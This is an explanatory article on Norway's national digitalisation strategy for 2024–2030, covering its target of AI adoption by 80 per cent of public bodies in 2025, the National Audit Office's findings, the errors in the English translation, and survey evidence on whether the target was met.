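# Norway's national digitalisation strategy for 2024–2030 and its targets for AI in government

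## How the 80 per cent target arose in 2024

*Fremtidens digitale Norge* ("The Digital Norway of the Future") is the Norwegian government's national digitalisation strategy for 2024 to 2030. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance published it in September 2024, aiming to make Norway the world's most digitalised country by 2030. The strategy calls for 80 per cent of government agencies to have adopted artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025, and all of them by 2030.

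Karianne Tung, the minister in charge, announced the 80 per cent target in April 2024, some months before the strategy came out. Her target covered the whole public sector, a far larger group than the government agencies in the strategy. Government agencies are bodies of the central state, such as ministries, directorates and state universities. The public sector also includes the counties and, above all, the municipalities, which run primary schools and most care of the elderly.

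### The new ministry and the 2020 AI strategy

Tung, a Labour politician, became minister of digitalisation on 16 October 2023 and held the post until September 2026. Her ministry opened on 1 January 2024 with about 130 staff from the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development, which had handled digitalisation until then. John Krogstie of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) has compared the new ministry's remit to that of the Ministry of Government Administration and Reform, which existed nearly twenty years earlier.

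The digitalisation ministry had little power to make public bodies use AI. Under Norway's sector principle, each ministry is responsible for its own field, so hospitals take instructions from the health ministry and the Tax Administration from the finance ministry. *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2024) gives the fullest account of how this worked for AI. It was published by Riksrevisjonen, the National Audit Office, which audits the government on behalf of the Norwegian parliament, the Storting. Officials at the digitalisation ministry told the auditors that they could mainly offer guidance, through the Data Protection Authority and the Digitalisation Agency (Digdir), which runs shared digital services. The government's Digitalisation Circular, a set of standing instructions, also requires agencies to keep their data in good order. In most sectors, though, each agency decided for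 itself whether to use AI. Other ministries defended this to the auditors by saying that a ministry sets goals and the agency picks the tools, an arrangement that a national target for one particular tool does not easily fit.

Norway already had an AI strategy from January 2020, which contained 51 measures, ethical principles taken from a European Commission expert group, and a very broad definition of AI. The National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024), the official English version of the audit, gives the definition as systems that "perform actions based on interpreting and processing structured or unstructured data" to reach a given goal. A neural network that classifies cells under a microscope meets this definition. So does a software robot that handles invoices by fixed if-then rules, although the robot may fall outside the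 definition in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, which Norway is to adopt through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement.

It is hard to tell how much the 2020 strategy achieved. The ministry told the auditors that it had completed or started most of the measures, but nobody had evaluated the strategy systematically or kept an overview of AI use in the state. The ministry's status list, which the Storting has published, is somewhat generous. For example, the ministry marked a measure to continue working with the University of Oslo on clear legal language as "followed up", while noting that the agreement had ended on 1 January 2024. In *Hva vil egentlig regjeringen vil bruke KI-milliarden på*, Morten Irgens and Christen Krogh, both at the university OsloMet, wrote that the strategy had already failed. They welcomed a new billion kroner for AI research but worried that the government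 would spend it within the same strategy.

### Tung's statement and Lisa Reutter's objection

The public broadcaster NRK reported Tung's target on 16 April 2024. The technology site Digi.no summarised NRK's story the same day in *Digitaliseringsministeren får kritikk for offentlig KI-mål* (2024), reporting that she wanted 80 per cent of the public sector to use AI *innen 2025*. The phrase usually translates as "by 2025", which could mean by the start or the end of that year.

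Tung's first reason was better services. Implement Consulting Group's *The AI opportunity for eGovernment in Norway* (2025), a consultancy report for Google, quotes a 2024 government statement in which she called AI "the tool we need for better, safer and simpler services". Her second reason was labour. Norway will have markedly fewer people of working age per pensioner, and more of them will have to work in health and care. Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsforum skal sette fart på digital og grønn omstilling* reports that when the government convened a new advisory forum on digitalisation in 2024, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that few tools could help as much with demographic change, the energy transition and national security. Tung said at the same event that faster use of AI would free up labour and create new jobs.

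The figures behind the labour argument are uncertain. In September 2024 the National Audit Office of Norway presented to the press a government commission's forecast that municipal health and care services alone would need over 100,000 more full-time equivalents by 2040. It also cited an estimate by the consultancy Menon Economics that full use of existing AI could save the public sector work equal to 155,000 full-time equivalents a year. In October 2025 the National Audit Office published a clarification about the second figure. Menon had asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, how far AI could be used in different kinds of job, and had multiplied the answers by employment statistics. Menon had warned that the result would be imprecise. The estimate is a guess about what might be technically possible, and it does not show how much labour a given agency saves by starting to use AI.

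The first prominent critic was Lisa Reutter, a postdoctoral researcher who had studied the Norwegian public sector's use of AI since 2018. She told NRK that the target was "so unrealistic that I almost have to laugh a little". She also thought that one has to find the problems before devising solutions, and that the target lacked accompanying funding, skills and political goals.

The evidence at the time supported Reutter's complaint about feasibility. Krogstie's *Anvendelse av kunstig intelligens (KI) i Norge* drew on several national surveys and noted that AI was spreading more slowly than the minister expected, in both private business and the public sector. Later surveys of government agencies make the target look much less unrealistic. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år*, 70 per cent of agencies reported using AI about a year and a half after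 autumn 2023. But those surveys exclude municipalities, which were part of the target Reutter laughed at.

Her point about problems and solutions does not depend on the number. Tung did have a problem in mind, the national labour shortage, but the target counts organisations. A directorate with one chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its casework around machine learning. To connect the target with the shortage, the government would have had to say what an organisation must do with AI to count as a user. Tung offered no such threshold when she defended the target in writing that August.

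### The National Audit Office's study

On 2 September 2024, weeks before the strategy came out, the National Audit Office published its study of AI in central government. Earlier surveys had relied on bodies that volunteered to take part. The auditors instead sent five questions to 214 government agencies, health trusts (the state enterprises that run the hospitals) and wholly state-owned companies, and 194 answered. The survey excluded the ministries, the defence sector, the county governors and the state's investment funds, among others.

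A longer questionnaire then went to 143 people with professional responsibility for AI systems. The auditors kept the answers of 104 of them, from 66 bodies, who described 189 systems out of about 300. They also examined four systems in depth:

- the Tax Administration's model for picking out tax deductions to check
- a model that helps the Labour Inspection Authority choose which businesses to inspect
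- the Public Service Pension Fund's model for checking pension payments after the event
- a microscope at St. Olavs Hospital that classifies cells for cancer diagnosis

The study covers 2018 to 2023, and the auditors gathered their data between February 2023 and March 2024. Some of the data was public before Tung spoke, because the auditors had attached a first mapping of AI systems to a 2023 report on data sharing.

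Fewer than half of the roughly 200 bodies had experience of developing or using AI. Of the rest, under 20 per cent planned to start. Among the bodies with experience, 56 per cent knew of only one to three projects, and just over 10 per cent had ten or more. Nearly 70 per cent of all reported projects sat under four ministries, with health far ahead. Most bodies said their systems largely did what they had hoped. The tax deduction model, in operation since 2014, had made inspections considerably more efficient. But there were so few systems overall that the auditors found few cases where AI had made the state much more productive.

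Over half of the systems used only simple models to interpret data. The true share may have been higher because the sample leaned towards more advanced systems. People with more than three systems were asked to describe only the three most relevant, and technical sophistication was one criterion for relevance.

The National Audit Office compared its figure of "under half" with the 80 per cent target, telling the press that there was a long way to go to the minister's target. The comparison is shaky because the auditors' counting rules pushed the figure both up and down. They used the definition from the 2020 strategy, which includes simple software robots, so an agency with one invoice robot counted as having experience of AI. They acknowledged that a stricter definition would have given a significantly lower number of AI systems. But they counted off-the-shelf tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft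 365 Copilot only where a body had adapted the tool or built it into a system of its own, which excluded an agency whose whole staff merely drafted letters in ChatGPT.

There is no obvious way to work out how far the two effects cancel out. The second was surely growing while the auditors collected their data, because generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) had become easy to get only in late 2022 and its use was rising quickly. The auditors also didn't survey any municipalities, although Tung's target included them. "Under half" fairly describes the share of state bodies that had built or tailored some kind of automated system by 2023, but it is a poor baseline for the target. The strategy used a different one, 43 per cent.

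### The missing preconditions

AI had spread little in government, and the National Audit Office concluded that important preconditions for wider use were still not in place. It looked first at the law. Around 40 per cent of respondents to the long questionnaire found it difficult to protect privacy when developing AI, and many bodies were unsure whether they had a legal basis for using personal data. The pension fund had a clear basis in its own act, but the welfare administration Nav, which is under the same ministry, still did not, although the Data Protection Authority had raised the problem with it in January 2022. The government had undertaken in its 2020 strategy to review legislation that stood in the way of AI, but the auditors found that no such review had taken place. The ministry replied that the strategy did not call for a broad review.

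The Data Protection Authority also ran a "regulatory sandbox", in which it advised selected projects on privacy law. Only five state projects had taken part since it opened in November 2020, and the authority lacked the capacity for more.

About half of the respondents had struggled with poor data or poor access to data. The auditors estimated that only a quarter of the agencies subject to the Digitalisation Circular met its requirements for sharing data through the national data catalogue. Several bodies lacked adequate infrastructure for storing and analysing large datasets, and small ones could not easily afford to build it. A lack of legal and IT skills was among the largest obstacles, and some managers had unrealistic expectations. The auditors also wanted better language resources in Sámi and in Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian, because a handful of foreign companies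 develop the underlying models with little regard for these languages.

Agencies that used AI paid uneven attention to the 2020 ethical principles. Over 60 per cent had worked from written guidelines on data processing and privacy, but fewer than half of those with systems using personal data had guidelines on testing the results for bias. The auditors studied four projects closely, and none of the teams had analysed whether their system worked equally well for different groups of people. The teams reasoned that the same calculation applied to everyone and that a human always took part in the decision. The auditors did not accept this, because a system that only advises a caseworker can also discriminate.

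The National Audit Office blamed weak coordination for all this. An interministerial working group on AI had existed since 2018, but the auditors found no evidence that the ministry had used it for anything beyond exchanging information. Digdir's only task under the 2020 strategy had been to write a guide to responsible AI, and the guide it published in 2023 gave little concrete advice. The overall verdict was "not satisfactory" (*ikke tilfredsstillende*), the mildest of the office's three grades of criticism. It applied to the ministry and its cooperation with other ministries, although most of the evidence came from before the ministry existed. The auditors did not think the sector principle excused the result. They thought AI development could not be left to each ministry and sector alone, and that continuing the existing coordination would not be enough.

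### The minister's reply

Tung had answered on 7 August 2024, in a letter that the National Audit Office printed in full as an annex. She contested none of the findings. She agreed that the public sector had to become better at using AI, and wrote that the government had created her ministry because it had seen many of the same weaknesses. She also wrote that the sector principle is strong in Norway and can hinder digitalisation, because several sectors often share the same problems.

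The measures in the letter were mostly plans. The minister promised to develop the ministry's existing instruments, including the Digitalisation Circular and a scheme for co-financing digital projects across sectors. She also promised to work with three other ministers on a national infrastructure for AI, with computing power and language models suited to Norwegian and Sámi. A structure for enforcing the AI Act was to be in place by 2026. She would follow up quickly on a proposed data-sharing law, expand Digdir's guidance and consider how to raise digital skills. The billion kroner for research, spread over five years, was to pay for four to six AI centres starting in 2025.

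Nearly every precondition on the auditors' list has a counterpart in the letter. But a national infrastructure and a data-sharing law could hardly do much for adoption by 2025, so agencies that had not yet started would have to reach the target largely without them. They would presumably buy ready-made tools, a kind of use the auditors had left out of their count.

The National Audit Office had no further comments and sent the case to the Storting. In her letter, Tung had repeated her target of 80 per cent of the public sector. When the government published the strategy the following month, the 80 per cent target applied only to government agencies.

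## What the strategy commits the government to

Only one of the strategy's ten sections is about AI. Five sections cover what the government calls prerequisites: coordination of the public sector, digital infrastructure, security and emergency preparedness, privacy, and digital skills. The other five cover priority areas: data sharing, AI, the green and digital transitions, business, and a broad last section on trust, inclusion and children.

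*The Digital Norway of the Future*, the English edition of the strategy from the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, opens with fourteen goals for 2030 and gives a starting figure for most of them. Five of these goals appear below. The first uses a ranking compiled by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Area | Goal for 2030 | Baseline in the strategy |
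|---|---|---|
| Public-sector digitalisation | First among OECD countries | Fourth |
| Broadband | Everyone can get at least 1 Gbit/s download speed | 95.1 per cent |
| AI | All government agencies use it | 43 per cent |
| Data sharing | 60 per cent of private firms use public-sector data | 42 per cent |
| Skills | The share of agencies struggling to recruit ICT specialists falls by 15 per cent | 82.5 per cent |

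Some of the goals are more ambitious than others. A 15 per cent fall in the share of agencies struggling to recruit specialists would still leave about 70 per cent struggling. The AI goal requires every agency to use AI, so the government would miss it if even one small directorate did not.

The 80 per cent target for 2025, which is not among the fourteen, appears in the AI section of chapter 4 alongside a target of 100 per cent by 2030.

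### Whom the AI target covers

In the English version of that chapter, the Norwegian Government's *We will increase our efforts in prioritised areas*, the target applies to "80 per cent of government agencies". Tung's April target covered the whole public sector, so an English reader will conclude that the government had dropped municipalities and counties from it.

In the Norwegian original, the AI target applies to *offentlige virksomheter*, "public bodies", a term that includes municipalities, so it is not limited to central government. The original uses *statlige virksomheter* for central government bodies alone, but the translator rendered both terms as "government agencies" in the sections on data sharing and AI. Among other errors, the translation replaces a reference to an EU copyright directive with one to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

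So the 80 per cent target kept the scope that Tung had given it in April, and the narrower version comes from the translation. But the Norwegian text itself contains two versions of the 2030 goal. In chapter 1, all state agencies (*statlige virksomheter*) are to use AI by 2030, while in chapter 4 the goal covers all public agencies (*offentlige virksomheter*), including municipalities.

This looks more like careless drafting than a deliberate retreat. On information security, the government distinguished between the two groups, setting one goal for government agencies and a lower one, 90 per cent, for municipalities. On AI, it set no separate goal for municipalities and gave no figure for how many already used it. The most likely reason for the narrower wording in chapter 1 is that the only available figure came from an audit of state bodies.

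The strategy clarified the 2025 deadline by replacing April's ambiguous *innen 2025* with *i løpet av 2025*, "in the course of 2025", which gave public bodies until 31 December. The English "in 2025" is accurate. The 100 per cent target uses *innen* again, so it is unclear whether that deadline is the start or the end of 2030.

The English version also commits the government much more firmly than the Norwegian one. The Norwegian list of measures opens with *Regjeringen vil*, and *vil* can mean either "will" or "wants". Here it is followed by a clause about what other organisations are to do, so it most naturally means that the government wants 80 per cent of public bodies to have adopted AI. In the English list, the government promises to "ensure" this, although it had little power to do so.

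### What counts as adoption

Chapter 4 refers to public bodies that "have adopted" AI (*tatt i bruk*, "taken into use"). The goal in chapter 1 is for agencies to use AI in carrying out their tasks (*i sin oppgaveløsning*), which the English edition translates as "task management". The chapter 1 wording is slightly stricter, since it should rule out a pilot project that ended years ago. Neither wording comes with a threshold. The AI section explains generative AI and large language models, but it does not define AI itself or set a minimum number of users, systems or tasks.

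In practice, then, whoever ran the next survey would decide what the target meant. The baseline shows how much room that left.

### Where the 43 per cent came from

An endnote attributes the figure to the study by the National Audit Office (Riksrevisjonen). In that study, 85 of the 194 bodies that answered the auditors' letter, or 43.8 per cent, reported some experience with AI. The audit office rounded this to 44 per cent, and the government presumably dropped the decimal to get 43.

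A bigger problem is that the auditors had not measured how many agencies use AI. They asked three questions and counted a body if it said yes to any of them:

- Had it adopted AI, or did it have a project under way to do so?
- Had it used AI in a one-off project, since finished, at any time from 2018?
- Had it broken off a process in which it had considered, developed or used AI?

The strategy reports a share of agencies that use AI "today", but the figure comes from auditors who had counted agencies with any "experience" with AI. The auditors' term was reasonable, but it would include a directorate that looked into a chatbot in 2019 and dropped the idea. The figure was also dated, because the auditors had sent their letters in spring 2023, well over a year before the strategy appeared. Of the 189 systems that officials later described to the auditors in detail, 101 were in use and 88 were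 still under development.

The figure also describes the wrong group. It includes health trusts, 73 per cent of which had experience with AI, and wholly state-owned companies, 44 per cent of which did. Among government agencies alone, the share was 36 per cent. The auditors said in a footnote that they would use *statlige virksomheter* to include the companies, which may have caused the mix-up. A separate survey of state employers, reported by Teknisk Ukeblad, found 34 per cent in autumn 2023.

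The auditors left out ordinary use of tools like ChatGPT, so their findings do not by themselves show that 43 per cent was too high. But the government should have noticed the tension within its own document. Two pages after the list of goals, it cited an earlier mapping by the same auditors and wrote that only a few organisations had AI solutions in practical use.

### The firm commitments

The AI section ends with sixteen measures, starting with the adoption target. Only a handful of the others describe something an outsider could later confirm was done.

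The strategy's clearest commitments concern law. The government undertook to implement the AI Act in Norwegian law and set up a national structure for supervising it. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people and society, and requires states to have authorities that can enforce it. Norway first had to incorporate it into the EEA Agreement, which the government wanted to do "as quickly as possible". The strategy leaves out the 2026 date that Tung had given the auditors for an enforcement structure. The government also noted that the Act did not regulate most of the AI systems then in use. The Act would therefore matter more for systems that agencies might build later than for the tools they would need to meet the 80 per cent target.

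Two other legal measures were fairly definite. The government would amend sector-specific laws as AI spread and clarify when developers may lawfully use copyrighted works in text and data mining. It also promised to review the Health Research Act, which had hardly changed since 2009.

The government also promised to use the Digitalisation Circular to require all government agencies to follow principles of ethical and responsible AI when they adopt AI systems. The seven principles, which had previously been only guidance, date from the 2020 AI strategy and cover human control, technical safety, privacy, transparency, equal treatment, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. The government conceded that such principles can seem general and that organisations find them hard to apply, and it promised better guidance from Digdir.

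The Circular applies to government agencies, but the target also covers municipalities, so the government was urging municipalities to adopt AI without placing them under the same requirement. The promise appears only in the running text, and the list of measures reduces it to "ensure responsible development and use of AI in the public sector".

The strategy attaches only one sum of money to AI, the billion kroner for research that Tung had mentioned to the auditors, or NOK 200 million a year over five years. This comes on top of about NOK 850 million that already went to research on AI and robotics through the Research Council of Norway, the state's main research funder. The strategy also repeats the promise of research centres. Neither commitment was new, since the endnote refers to an announcement from 2023. The money was for researchers, so agencies could not use it to clean up their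 data or pay for software licences.

Two of the six measures on data sharing are firm enough that it will be clear whether the government has carried them out. The government would propose a new data-sharing act, based on the report NOU 2024: 14, which a government-appointed commission delivered on 26 June 2024. It would also set up a national prioritisation council, similar to Ireland's Open Data Governance Board, to advise on which public datasets to make available first. The council would only advise, and the act would still need a majority in the Storting.

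The nearest equivalent in the section on skills is a promise of another strategy, on skills for digital change in the public sector. The government would draw it up with KS, the association of Norway's municipalities and counties.

### The promises to investigate

The strategy uses softer wording for much of what the National Audit Office had found missing. Its AI section aims to have a national infrastructure for AI in place by 2030, but in the list of measures the government commits only to "work to further develop" one.

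The government promised a study of how much computing power Norway will need in the coming years, and asked the Research Council to carry it out. The study follows an earlier assessment in which the Council concluded that demand was growing much faster than supply. Training large models requires supercomputers with graphics processors, and Norway had too few of these. Sigma2, a state-owned company, runs the largest national supercomputers together with the Research Council and four universities, and Norway also has access to machines through a European partnership.

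The plans for language models were more developed. The government wanted models that work in Bokmål, Nynorsk, the Sámi languages and Norwegian dialects, and that reflect conditions in Norway. It could build on the resources for Norwegian language technology that the National Library has developed since 2010, and on similar work for Sámi by a centre called Divvun with the Sámi Parliament. The main constraint is access to text for training. Public bodies hold a great deal of it, and the government would investigate how developers could use it without compromising privacy and security.

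It would also investigate whether they could use Lovdata, the database of Norwegian legislation and court rulings. This may be the most useful item on the list for casework. Norwegian law is specific to Norway, and a model trained on little of it will be poor at helping an official decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The government made much the same argument but did not commit to opening the database.

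The rest of the data-sharing section is similar. Digdir had reported that agencies everywhere were slow to put their data in order, although the Digitalisation Circular already required it, and it wanted to concentrate on data that people ask for. The government also admitted that neither Digdir nor the Data Protection Authority had the capacity to meet the demand for guidance on personal data. In response, it said it would "consider schemes" for more targeted guidance.

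On skills, the strategy commits the government to prioritising technical subjects when it allocates study places, following up its existing instructions to universities and considering changes to the national qualifications framework. These are sensible measures for a shortage of specialists, but a student who started a degree in autumn 2024 would not finish before the 2025 deadline.

Taken together, the firm commitments mostly concerned rules for AI and data, while the promises about resources were mostly to look into them.

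### Money and enforcement

In Chapter 5, the strategy's brief final chapter, the government wrote that it still needed to assess the economic and administrative consequences of the measures. As a starting point, each ministry was to cover any costs to the state within its existing budget, and the ordinary budget process would deal with the rest. The strategy does not estimate the cost of getting 80 per cent of public bodies to use AI.

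The target comes with no funding, although several bodies had told the auditors that AI systems cost too much for them to develop and run. A modest start was possible, since more than a third of the AI projects in the audit had cost under NOK 1 million. But without funding, the target favours the cheapest way to adopt AI, which by 2024 was to buy a few chatbot licences.

The ministry gained no new power to make agencies comply. In its chapter on governance, *We shall strengthen the prerequisites for digitalisation*, the Norwegian Government repeats Tung's promise to develop the ministry's existing instruments and promises new ones without specifying them. The existing instruments include three that work by persuasion or subsidy: Digdir's guidance, a forum called Skate for coordinating digital services, and the Co-Financing Mechanism, which supports projects that benefit society but would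 otherwise not go ahead. The government promised to strengthen the Co-Financing Mechanism.

The Digitalisation Circular comes closest to a binding instruction, but in the AI section it applies only to ethics. No rule would require an agency to adopt AI, though any agency that did would have to follow the ethical principles.

The ministries directly above the agencies have more control over them because they set the agencies' budgets and send them yearly instructions. The government wrote that the strategy would succeed only if every ministry took an active role. There was reason to doubt they would, since several had told the auditors that agencies should choose their own tools. Neither the Ministry of Finance nor the Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion had instructed any agency to adopt AI. The Ministry of Health and Care Services was more willing. In its 2024 instructions to the regional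 health authorities, it called for developing and spreading AI, among other technologies.

The government had even less control over the municipalities. Norway has more than 350 of them, each with its own elected council, and they outnumber the state bodies that the auditors surveyed. The strategy treats them as partners. The Circular requires government agencies to involve the municipal sector on an equal footing in national digital projects, and KS appoints the sector's representatives. The government also acknowledged that small municipalities lacked skills and capacity and risked falling behind. If "public bodies" includes municipalities, the ministry could only encourage most of the organisations covered by the 80 per cent target.

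To follow up the strategy, the government promised action plans for particular sectors and themes and said it would track the progress and effects of its measures. It did not name a survey for the AI target or set a consequence for missing it.

### First reactions

On 19 November 2024, two months after the strategy came out, the Storting's scrutiny committee dealt with the National Audit Office's audit of AI in government but said little about the new strategy. In Stortinget's *Riksrevisjonens undersøkelse av bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten*, members from eight parties, including Tung's Labour Party, backed the audit's conclusions and its level of criticism. They noted that Tung had referred to each minister's responsibility under the sector principle.

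Two parties on the left wanted more regulation. Audun Lysbakken of the Socialist Left Party cited his party's earlier proposal for an immediate moratorium on new commercial AI tools in the public sector, and a licensing scheme for companies that collect and use public and personal data. He and Seher Aydar of the Red Party also called it worrying that state bodies followed the ethical principles so unevenly. Neither mentioned the 80 per cent target in the committee's remarks, but a moratorium would have made it almost unreachable, since most bodies that had not yet started would depend on commercial tools.

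Industry's main concern was funding, and it said so before the strategy existed. NHO (the main employers' confederation), Abelia (NHO's association for technology and knowledge businesses) and Digital Norway (which promotes digitalisation among smaller firms) supported having a strategy but insisted that resources and action had to follow. Their submission, *Innspill til nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi*, drew on meetings with more than 60 companies. Abelia later argued that the government's budget proposal for 2026 gave too little priority to digitalisation to match the strategy's ambitions. Abelia's members stand to gain from such spending, but the budget was the right place to look for it, because chapter 5 had left the strategy's cost to the yearly budgets.

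## Whether the 2025 target was met

By the most natural count, the public sector missed the 80 per cent target. In early 2026, just after the deadline, 66 per cent of public bodies used AI to at least "some degree". The share rises to 92 per cent if bodies that used it only "to a small degree" are included. Government agencies were ahead of municipalities and may have reached 80 per cent on their own, but the latest separate figures for them are from the first half of 2025.

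### Government agencies

The ministry's preferred figure came from Arbeidsgiverbarometeret, a survey of heads of human resources in state bodies. In 2025, Teknisk Ukeblad reported that 70 per cent of agencies used AI, up from 34 per cent in autumn 2023.

*Generativ KI i statlige virksomheter* (2025), a study the ministry commissioned from the consultancies Rambøll and Comte Bureau, gives the wording of the question. HR heads had to say whether they knew if the rest of their organisation had adopted generative AI. In the study's version of the figures, 71 per cent said yes, 23 per cent said no and 6 per cent did not know. The question set no threshold, so an HR head who knew of one team using ChatGPT could answer yes.

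The National Audit Office did not count ordinary chatbot use, so the strategy's 43 per cent and the later 70 per cent are not directly comparable. The rise from 34 to 70 per cent within the HR survey is a better sign of growth.

The date of the survey of HR heads is also unclear. The consultants date it to June–August 2024 and report 122 respondents out of 196, but their footnotes refer to the next round. Digi.no's *KI-bruk er utbredt i statlige virksomheter* reports that 41 per cent of agencies used AI in HR work in a round with 122 respondents. The consultants put that share at 51 per cent, so their figures probably come from the later round. If the summer date were right, seven in ten agencies would have been using generative AI before the government published its strategy.

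Rambøll also runs *IT i praksis* ("IT in practice"), a yearly survey of the whole public sector, with Digdir, KS, NTNU and the trade association TEK Norge. Respondents, mostly heads of digitalisation, rate their organisation's adoption of AI on a five-point scale. Among state bodies, the share answering at least "to some degree" was 36 per cent in 2024 and 62 per cent in 2025. Only 63 of 130 state bodies answered in time in 2025, and those most interested in digital matters may have been the most likely to reply.

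Use within the agencies was much more limited. In an autumn 2024 survey of state employees, two in ten said they used generative AI in their jobs to some or a large degree, and about 15 per cent said it had changed how they worked to the same degree. Rambøll and Comte Bureau also interviewed about 40 people in ten agencies. All ten agencies had given staff access to at least one tool, but none had given all staff the licensed version of Microsoft Copilot, which can search internal documents.

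A later survey suggests that AI use then spread. In March 2026, over 1,160 state-employed members of the lawyers' union Juristforbundet answered its survey, *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2026). Of these, 56 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI in its work to some or a large degree, up from 42 per cent a year earlier; 6 per cent chose "a large degree". The share of lawyers who seldom or never used AI themselves fell from 66 to 39 per cent. Because these are shares of lawyers, large agencies weigh more than small ones, and the results can't be compared directly with the target.

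Statistics Norway (SSB) has the best sample. All 209 central government units in its 2025 survey answered, as did 353 of 357 municipalities, according to SSB's *Digitalisation and ICT in the public sector* (2025). SSB's 2026 questionnaire, *Digitalisering og IKT i offentlig sektor*, has yes-or-no questions about types of AI, including text generators and software robots. A search turned up no figures from either survey for the share of respondents using AI. Even a complete count would use a low threshold for AI use, since an agency with one chatbot or one robot could answer yes.

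### The whole public sector

*IT i praksis* is the main evidence for the public sector as a whole. The share of all public bodies using AI to at least some degree was 14 per cent in 2021, 25 per cent in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 54 per cent in 2025. It reached 66 per cent in Rambøll's *IT i praksis 2026* (2026), based on answers collected between February and April. Since 62 per cent chose "some degree", only about 4 per cent can have chosen anything higher.

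Another figure in the same report, 70 per cent, comes from a separate question about maturity and includes bodies that were only testing ready-made AI tools.

Rambøll gives response rates of 26 per cent for state bodies and 74 per cent for municipalities and counties, but these appear to be the two groups' shares of the 245 respondents (63 and 182), mistakenly reported as response rates. About half of Norway's municipalities and counties seem to have answered.

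A newer survey supports the same conclusion. *Tre av fire har tatt i bruk kunstig intelligens* (Wien, November 2026) reports that three in four respondents had adopted AI, although most municipalities made only limited use of it.

### How the threshold decides the answer

Krogstie's *Bruk av kunstig intelligens (KI) i norsk offentlig sektor* reanalyses the 2025 responses to the *IT i praksis* survey and shows how much the result depends on the definition of use. The data cover 273 responses, 188 from municipalities and 85 from state and county bodies.

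| What counts as use | State and county bodies | Municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| AI adopted at least "to a small degree" | Near 100 per cent | Near 80 per cent |
| Ready-made commercial models, such as ChatGPT | 73 per cent | 74 per cent |
| AI built into other systems or tools | 59 per cent | 45 per cent |
| AI work in the implementation or operating phase | 29 per cent | 3 per cent |
| AI work in the operating phase | 3 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

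A single year's survey can thus support almost any answer. The top row is too generous, because "a small degree" is only one step above the lowest option, "to a very small degree", which a body with no AI would presumably have to tick. Krogstie thought "some degree" came closer to real use.

The bottom rows probably undercount the organisations using AI, because respondents placed their organisation in only one phase. An agency with one working system and five at the planning stage might well have chosen an early phase. Half of the state and county bodies and three quarters of the municipalities placed themselves in the exploring and planning phase.

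The loosest threshold also makes the target nearly meaningless for central government, because agencies had almost met it by the time the government published it. In an earlier paper, using answers from 2024, Krogstie found that the state was already near 80 per cent if use "to a small degree" counted. He still judged the public sector to be far from real use of AI. A year later, he concluded that the target might appear met under a loose definition, but that it was unclear what this meant in practice.

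### What the users got out of it

Most bodies reported some benefit. Krogstie gives these shares for 2025, counting everyone who had seen the benefit to at least some degree:

| Benefit | State | Municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| Faster work | 65 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Time freed for other tasks | 62 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Better quality | 56 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Lower costs | 26 per cent | 21 per cent |
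| Fewer staff | 6 per cent | 6 per cent |

By 2026 the share of public bodies reporting faster work had risen to 83 per cent, according to Rambøll. The share reporting lower costs had reached 37 per cent, and the share reporting fewer staff had reached 10 per cent.

Tung had defended the target as a response to the coming labour shortage. The small number of staff cuts does not weaken that argument, because a service that cannot recruit mainly needs its existing employees to get more done. The amount of staff time freed is a better test, and on that measure the municipalities lagged by 20 percentage points. Much of the expected shortage is in their care services, where tools that draft documents are of limited use for physical work such as helping patients out of bed.

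The organisations estimated all these benefits themselves, and few could have checked them. Rambøll found that only one in ten state bodies had set concrete goals for what AI should achieve. It believes that most of the time saved is absorbed into individual employees' working days, without affecting the budget or changing how the organisation works.

Krogstie's data on how IT departments spend their time offer a partial check. Bodies that used AI to at least some degree spent 19.5 per cent of their IT time on new functions, against 14.5 per cent for the rest. That could mean AI frees time, but it is at least as likely that departments try new technology when they have time to spare. Bodies with AI built into their systems, where one would expect the largest effect, had no significant advantage over the others.

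The state lawyers were fairly positive. In Juristforbundet's survey, 68 per cent agreed at least somewhat that AI made them more efficient. The written comments were harsher, with complaints about invented legal sources, answers that took longer to check than they saved, and extra casework from complaints that members of the public had written with AI. Several lawyers found Copilot poorly suited to legal work. (The union used Copilot to summarise these comments.)

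Digitalisation in general has not made the state's IT cheaper. Central government's ICT spending rose 22 per cent after inflation between 2019 and 2024, according to *Spredt nytte konkret kostnad* (2026), a memo from DFØ, the government's agency for public and financial management. Digitalisation has also increased the need for ICT staff. The memo covers all digital systems, and its figures end before most agencies had started with AI, so they cannot show whether AI pays for itself, but they do make it unwise to assume savings that nobody has measured.

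### What held the others back

In 2025, 56 per cent of public-sector respondents called high investment costs a large or very large barrier to using AI, and 51 per cent said the same of legal problems. Cost was mainly a problem for municipalities. Rambøll and Comte Bureau found that 55 per cent of state bodies cited legal problems, while only 32 per cent cited cost. A year later, cost was still a major barrier for a larger share of municipalities (47 per cent) than of state bodies (23 per cent).

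Poor or inaccessible data was one of the National Audit Office's main concerns. The share of agencies naming it as an obstacle fell from 45 per cent in 2024 to 29 per cent in 2025. Agencies may have improved their data, but more likely many had started with chatbots, which can be of some use without an agency's own data.

In 2026 the largest barrier was a lack of skills, which 42 per cent rated as a large or very large barrier. Uncertainty about risks such as discrimination and security breaches had grown fastest, from 25 to 37 per cent, although Rambøll had changed the question slightly. Rambøll interprets the increase as a sign that organisations have progressed far enough to face the real dilemmas, but this can only partly explain it, because the bodies that had not started named the same two barriers.

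Only one in seven public bodies felt that national authorities gave them good support on AI, a gap that the government's new guidance unit, KI Norge, is meant to fill. In a telephone poll of about 1,000 people for the same report, 39 per cent opposed public bodies using AI to support decisions about them, as did half of those aged 16 to 24.

### Were the critics wrong?

In April 2024, Lisa Reutter called the 80 per cent target almost laughably unrealistic. She was more wrong than right about how quickly adoption would grow. One in five public bodies used AI to at least some degree at the time, and two in three did two years later. That was 14 points short of the target, but closer than most people would have predicted from the flat figures for 2021 to 2024.

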